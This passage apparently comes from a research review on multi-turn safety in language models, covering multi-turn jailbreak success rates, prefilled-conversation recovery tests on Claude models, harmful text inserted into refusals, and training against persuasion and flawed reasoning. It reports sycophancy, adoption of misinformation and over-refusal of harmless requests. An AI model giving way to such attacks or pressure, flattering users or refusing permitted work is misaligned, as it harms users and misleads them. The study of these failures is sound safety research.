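If 20 of 100 conversations fail at turn two and 8 of the remaining 80 fail at turn three, the probability of staying safe through turn three, S(3), is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Conversations that end safely before the tenth turn are included in the calculation until they end. In the original models, the probability of staying safe fell quickly and often dropped below one half. The trained models stayed safe for longer on all five sets.

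On the 3-billion-parameter model, the same two training steps raised multi-turn safety from 12.55 to 55.54 with whole conversations but only to 17.14 with single exchanges. This supports the explanation that models lack practice with long conversations. TRACE shows that single exchanges can still help if training targets the right tokens. But ordinary training on single exchanges could do harm in its tests. On Qwen 3.6 27B, every competing method raised the average success rate of multi-turn attacks above its original 47.14%.

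Neither study shows that the models learned to abandon their own harmful answers, because a model also does better on these tests if it refuses to make the first small concession and so never has a harmful answer to abandon. A test of recovery would place the same concessions in each model's context, both before and after training.

### Turning back and holding firm

In one Anthropic test, newer Claude models had to continue real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly, with the older models' replies presented as their own. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. In conversations where Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some of these conversations may have needed no correction, because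 the second set was not limited to bad replies. Still, Opus 4.5's results suggest that learning to turn back from bad answers on one subject does not ensure that a model will do so on another.

Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushing back, which users could find excessive. It had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

A model that readily abandons its earlier answers could also abandon a correct refusal. The experiments with inserted refusals suggest that consistency gives refusals some protection, but that protection is weak. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusal. The models followed the latest text, so training them to continue any refusal they start would not be enough.

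Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, measured the trade-off on factual questions. They generated debates between two models, then used pairs of replies to train models to prefer the reply that led to more correct answers later in the debate. They trained one version only to resist wrong challenges, another only to accept right ones, and a third on equal numbers of both kinds of example. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

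| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Training only to resist made the model's answers stable but much less accurate on average, with large differences between training runs. A test that looks only at whether the model changes its mind would miss this. The researchers therefore also used a test in which the model's current answer was right half the time and wrong half the time:

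balanced accuracy = ½ × [P(keeps its answer | answer right) + P(adopts the right answer | answer wrong)]

A model that always keeps its answer or always gives way scores 50%. Three untrained models averaged 48.87%, and balanced training raised the average to 63.88%. The trained models mostly changed their answer when they assigned the alternative a higher probability. They had learned to compare the two answers instead of preferring their own or the other speaker's.

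Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, applied a similar idea to safety. They started a reasoning model's private reasoning with text from another model that favoured helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to reject that reasoning to earn it.

When harmful requests came with an unsafe opening, an 8-billion-parameter model answered safely 45.05% of the time before training, 79.23% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 98.70% after this method. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the model's helpfulness on XSTest from 90.40% to 78.00%, while this method left it at 91.87%. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar gain in safety, but neither method made it less helpful.

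One of their control experiments suggests why models learn to follow earlier text. When the researchers started the reasoning with safe text instead, the model became less safe than with no added text. It could earn the reward by continuing the safe text, without judging the request. Ordinary chat training may have a similar effect, because the earlier assistant turns in its data are usually good and following them usually works.

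When every harmful request in training had a misleading opening, the model was less safe than when half did, apparently because it never learned to start reasoning safely on its own. Raising the share also made the model less helpful on harmless requests. Only the harmful requests had misleading openings in these runs, so the model was never trained to overrule a mistaken refusal.
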